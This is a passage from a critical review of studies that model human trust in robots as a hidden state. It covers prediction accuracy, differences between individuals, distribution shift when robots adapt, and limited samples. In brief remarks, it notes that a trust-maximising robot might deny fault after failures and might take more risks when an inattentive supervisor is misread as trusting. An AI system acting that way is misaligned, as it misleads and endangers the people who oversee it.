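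More detailed measures of behaviour may reveal more about people's trust. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues tested this in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026). Fourteen students and research staff held a beaker while a robot arm poured in a supposedly hazardous chemical, which was really coarse salt. They repeatedly said which of two robot movements they trusted more. A classifier predicted these preferences with 84% accuracy from measures such as reaction time and attention to the task.

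That figure is probably too high. The researchers expanded 210 real comparisons to 840 by adding synthetic ones, apparently before setting the test data aside. They labelled each synthetic comparison by a majority vote of the five nearest real ones, which makes it easier to predict because the classifier may have trained on those real cases. The signs of trust also differed between people. One participant tended to prefer the new movement when paying more attention to the task, and another when paying less, so a model with the same observation probabilities for everyone would be wrong about one of them.

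If a planner's reward depends only on the task, it makes little difference whether the hidden state is called trust or readiness to rely on the robot, as long as it predicts interventions. The distinction matters when the reward includes trust itself, or when someone uses the model to conclude that people's trust has gone up.

### Does the model predict responses it was not fitted to?

The direct way to test a model's predictions is to fit the model to data from some people and predict the responses of others. Mangalindan and colleagues, Akash and colleagues, and Zahedi and colleagues do not report such a test. They tried their policies on new people, which checks the models indirectly. In the object-collection study, the difference between the two robots was much larger than the model predicts.

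Accuracy alone would be a poor score for this test. Supervisors relied on the robot in 81.5% of its solo attempts at hard objects, so a rule that always predicts reliance is right 81.5% of the time. Now suppose that a robot could read the supervisor's trust perfectly. Using the fitted probabilities, it would predict reliance under high trust and intervention under low trust. If trust is high 76% of the time, it would be right in

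0.76 × 0.94 + 0.24 × 0.57 = 0.85

or 85% of attempts. Perfect knowledge of trust would add less than four percentage points. A better score is the probability that the model gave to what each person actually did. The rule's geometric average would be 0.62 and the trust-reading robot's 0.71, so a useful model that has to infer trust should fall somewhere in between.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, tested predictions over time by fitting a separate model to each of 16 people in a driving simulator. Trust changes from second to second according to

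T_(k+1) = a · T_k + b · d_k + c

where d_k is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Perceived risk and workload follow equations of the same form. The driver uses the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, risk is below one, or workload is above one. This gives 12 parameters per person, which the researchers estimated from the driver's occasional ratings and use of the automation.

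When it was fitted to the whole drive, the model reproduced use of the automation with more than 80% accuracy for 13 of the 16 people. For the seven people it fitted best, the researchers then refitted the model to the first half of each drive and predicted the second half. The accuracies were 36%, 41%, 67%, 82%, 82%, 88% and 100%. They averaged 71%, compared with 88% when the model was fitted to the whole drive.

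Even high accuracy should be compared with that of a constant guess. For one of the seven people, the model fitted to the whole drive is right 90% of the time even though it never predicts a switch between automated and manual driving. For another driver, the model did better than a constant guess. From about five minutes of driving and seven sets of ratings, it predicted all three times that driver took over in the second half of the drive.

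Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, compared a hidden-trust model with a much simpler rule based on the robot's record. They used data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The rule predicts

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a different fixed amount to β. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers took typical starting values and increments for α and β from the other 38 people, then adjusted them to fit that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

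On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.072 for this rule, 0.101 for a linear time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo, Xu and Dudek's model, in which trust is a hidden variable. But OPTIMo normally infers trust partly from human behaviour such as interventions, and Guo and Yang removed those inputs so that all three models used the same data. Their result therefore does not show that a simple rule beats a hidden-state model that can use people's responses. They also do not report the error from repeating each person's last known rating, which might be small because most people's trust settled as the trials went on.

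Guo and Yang think their rule did well partly because it makes trust change less as a person gains experience. Suppose α starts at 60 and β at 40, a success adds 20 to α, and a failure adds 50 to β. A failure on the first trial lowers trust from 0.60 to 0.40. After 50 successes, trust is 0.96, and a failure lowers it only to 0.92. In the two-level model from the object-collection study, a failure on a hard object lowers a belief of 1 to 0.67, however many successes came before. Guo and Yang's rule effectively has a larger state than that model, because the sum of α and β records how much experience the person has.

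*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021) reports a comparison more favourable to hidden-state models. Online participants watched recordings of a partly automated car driving through ten intersections. They pressed a key when they wanted to take over and rated their trust after each intersection. On data left out of the fit, a model with trust as a continuous hidden state had a mean squared error of 0.518, compared with 0.602 for linear regression. The regression could use the person's ratings from the previous two intersections, while the hidden-state model had to infer trust from take-overs and driving conditions. It is surprising that the regression still had the larger error, so it may have been a weak baseline.

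The hidden-state model predicted take-overs less well. Its F1 score, which combines missed take-overs and false alarms, was 0.42. If both kinds of error were equally common, the model predicted 42% of take-overs, and 42% of its alarms were correct. A planner that relied on these predictions to avoid interruptions would often be wrong.

### Does one model fit everyone?

Akash and colleagues explicitly assume that a common model can represent the general population, and the object-collection, delivery and helping studies also pool their participants. A pooled model can fit the average without describing any individual correctly. Suppose half of all people lose trust for good after a single failure, and the other half never lose it. If everyone in the log sees one failure, the pooled model puts the chance of keeping trust after a failure at 50%. It then predicts that one person in eight will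 still trust the robot after three failures, when half of all people will.

Liu and colleagues looked for such groups among 138 of their participants. They described each person with 12 numbers, such as initial trust and how fast trust fell after the car braked late and hard. A clustering algorithm split them into 102 "confident" and 36 "skeptical" people. The skeptical group started with less trust, lost it faster and had less trust during recovery.

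| Hidden-state model fitted to | Mean squared error for trust | F1 score for take-overs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.518 | 0.423 |
| Confident group | 0.381 | 0.468 |
| Skeptical group | 0.289 | 0.650 |

The separate models cut the trust error by 31% on average, weighted by group size. Splitting people by age cut it by only 5%, and splitting them by gender or driving style slightly increased it, so demographic information is a poor substitute for watching how someone's trust develops.

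The 31% improvement overstates what a car could achieve with a new driver, because Liu and colleagues formed the groups from the same ratings that the models then predicted. Grouping people this way automatically removes some of the error. If half the participants always rated their trust at 80 and the other half at 40, a single prediction of 60 would always be off by 20. Predicting each group separately would remove that error, even though nobody's trust changed. The F1 scores are also hard to compare, since F1 tends to be higher in a group that takes over more often. A model that always predicts a take-over scores 0.18 if take-overs happen 10% of the time and 0.57 if they happen 40% of the time. The researchers suggest that a short interaction could be enough to place a new driver in a group, but they did not test this.

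Other studies also find that people differ, but the types and their number vary from study to study. Guo and Yang describe three types: people whose trust follows the proposed rule, "oscillators" whose trust fluctuates and "disbelievers" who hardly ever trust the drones. One of the two measures they used for clustering was the rule's prediction error, so the oscillators are partly the people whom the rule predicts badly. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fits individual models to supervisors of an autonomous robot and classes 59.2% of them as ambivalent, 32.6% as pessimistic and 8.2% as optimistic. These percentages match 29, 16 and only 4 people. The names seem to reflect whether good and bad performance affect trust equally or one affects it more.

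People may also differ in which hidden state matters. In Jeevanandam and Jain's fitted models, trust crossed the threshold for using the automation for nine of the 16 drivers, sometimes along with perceived risk or workload. For three others, only perceived risk crossed it. A model whose only hidden state is trust would attribute those three drivers' take-overs to a loss of trust, and the robot might then try to repair trust that had not fallen.

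A fully separate model for each person needs a lot of data from that person. Guo and Yang's method is a practical compromise, because it starts from what is typical of other people and adjusts as the new person gives ratings. Most of the benefit seems to come early. The error was 0.076 when the person rated the first five trials and 0.068 when they rated the first 40. In both cases, they then rated every tenth trial. A planner that never asks for ratings would have to make the same adjustment from responses alone, which contain less information.

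### What happens when the robot starts adapting?

Akash and colleagues fitted their model to missions in which the robot used the same display for all 15 buildings, but their policies can change the display at every building. With three displays, there are 3^15, or about 14 million, possible sequences per mission, and the logs contain three of them. In the helping study, each participant's robot behaved consistently for five rounds, while the learned policy could make a new choice in each of nine rounds. With two options per round, there are 512 possible sequences, four of which are consistent in this way.

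This is a distribution shift, which means that a model is used in situations that differ systematically from the data it was fitted to. In the armour study, for example, the logs can show how people react to a display only when the previous display was the same:

P(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t, a_(t−1) = a_t)

The planner uses this as if it were P(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t), regardless of the previous display. The two are equal if the Markov assumption holds and the hidden state captures everything relevant about the past. They could easily differ in the rescue game. A person the robot freed twice and then ignored may feel let down in a way that a person it never helped would not.

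Akash and colleagues, who acknowledge this gap, suggest retraining their model on data that include rapid changes in the display.

The delivery study has a less obvious version of this problem. Each delivery introduced a robot with a new name, so that no robot used more than one kind of message. But a single robot that followed a trust-maximising policy would deny fault after some failures and give a long explanation after others. People might find this inconsistency suspicious, but the logs contain no data on whether they would.

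The object-collection study is in a better position because its robot asked for help at random, so each log mixes requests and attempts. But some of the policy's behavior is still rare in the logs. After an intervention on the first hard object, the correct belief update leads the robot to ask for help on each of the next seven hard objects. A robot asking at random at a rate of 0.33 would do this about once in every 2,300 runs of seven hard objects.

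Randomised logging would help most in the armour and helping studies. If the robot picked a display at random for each building, the researchers could fit one model that uses only the current display and another that also uses the previous one. If the second model did not predict new people's responses any better, it would be reasonable to ignore the previous display.

Logs of randomly chosen actions also allow a check that needs no model of the person. In a five-round version of the rescue game with random choices, each participant would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting the same actions the policy would have chosen. Among 540 people, about 17 would get those actions, and their average result would be an unbiased but noisy estimate of how well the policy works. With nine rounds, only about one would, so the researchers would need far more people or a direct test of the policy.

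The other remedy is to refit the model to logs of the robot running the policy. This may take several rounds, because a refitted model leads to a new policy, which creates new situations. The robot should also keep making some random choices, because a policy that always asks for help when trust is low, for example, produces no data on what would have happened if the robot had tried the task itself. Neither remedy helps with effects that take longer to appear than the logs last, or with people who change their behaviour once they learn what the robot is trying to do.

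### Why a rising belief does not show that the person changed

Zahedi and colleagues found that the robot's belief rose faster under their learned policy, and they describe this as shaping the person's inferred state faster. But the belief comes from the model under test, so it can rise even if the person's actual state doesn't change.

In the object-collection model, the belief that trust is high is 0.30 after an intervention on the first hard object. Each request for help on a hard object then raises this belief in the prediction step, because the fitted model gives low trust a 0.13 chance of becoming high. After seven requests the belief is 0.74, although the supervisor's responses have provided no information, since everyone takes the joystick when asked. The errors on the parameters are also consistent with requests repairing no trust. In that case, the correct belief would still be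 0.30, and the supervisor would rely on the robot's next attempt with probability 0.58, not the 0.81 that the robot predicts.

The same thing happens in the rescue game whenever the person is trapped. The robot chooses whether to help and sees no response, so its belief changes only according to the transition model. Comparing policies by their beliefs is also biased towards the learned policy. Even if none of the robot's actions had any real effect on people, chance errors in the fit would make some actions look effective. The planner would favour those actions, and the robot's belief would rise faster than under a policy that ignored the model.

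Evidence that people changed has to come from something the model did not produce, such as how often they help or what they say in a questionnaire. The trust questionnaires after the object-collection test meet this standard, though the difference between the two robots was modest. Zahedi and colleagues note that their conclusions rest on inferred patterns of behaviour, not verified motivations.

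The test data could also be used to check the model's calibration. The 100 participants had roughly 500 opportunities to help the robot, and the model predicts the probability of help before each one. If people helped in about 80% of the cases where the model predicted 80%, and the same held for other predictions and for all five robots, the belief would be much more credible. If people helped less often than predicted after a series of rescues, the model would be overestimating the effect of being rescued.

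### Students, online workers and an hour of interaction

| Study | People in the fit | Who they were | Length of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object collection | 33 | First- and second-year students | 71 trials in about an hour |
| Delivery | 16 | Online participants, median age 35 | 60 deliveries in about an hour |
| Armour advice | 196 | Online workers | 45 buildings |
| Rescue game | 540 | Online participants, average age 37 | Five rounds |

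All four robots were simulated, and a failure meant losing points or time. A nurse whose patient gets the wrong medicine may lose trust faster than the delivery model predicts, and may not accept the same explanations.

The first three studies also excluded 34 of their 279 participants (12%), mostly because they seemed inattentive. This makes the data cleaner, but real supervisors are sometimes inattentive too. If a supervisor is looking at their phone and doesn't step in when the robot reaches for a hard object, the model would count this as a sign of trust. The robot might then take more risks while nobody is watching.

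Guo and Yang's participants also spent about an hour with the drones, and the researchers call for tests over longer interactions. These would help decide between their rule and the two-level model, whose predictions diverge over time. The rule predicts that a failure in the second month hardly matters to someone who has seen thousands of successes, while the two-level model predicts that it is as damaging as a failure in the first hour. Novelty may also wear off. The people in Fink and colleagues' study who chose the self-driving car were choosing it for a single ride, and curiosity is a weaker reason to choose it for the hundredth.

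Because each study in the table covers a single session, none of the fitted models includes a transition between sessions. A robot that meets the same supervisor again the next morning could keep yesterday's belief or go back to the starting probability of 0.82. If yesterday's final belief was 0.30, keeping it would lead the robot to ask for help with the first hard object, while resetting would lead it to try alone.
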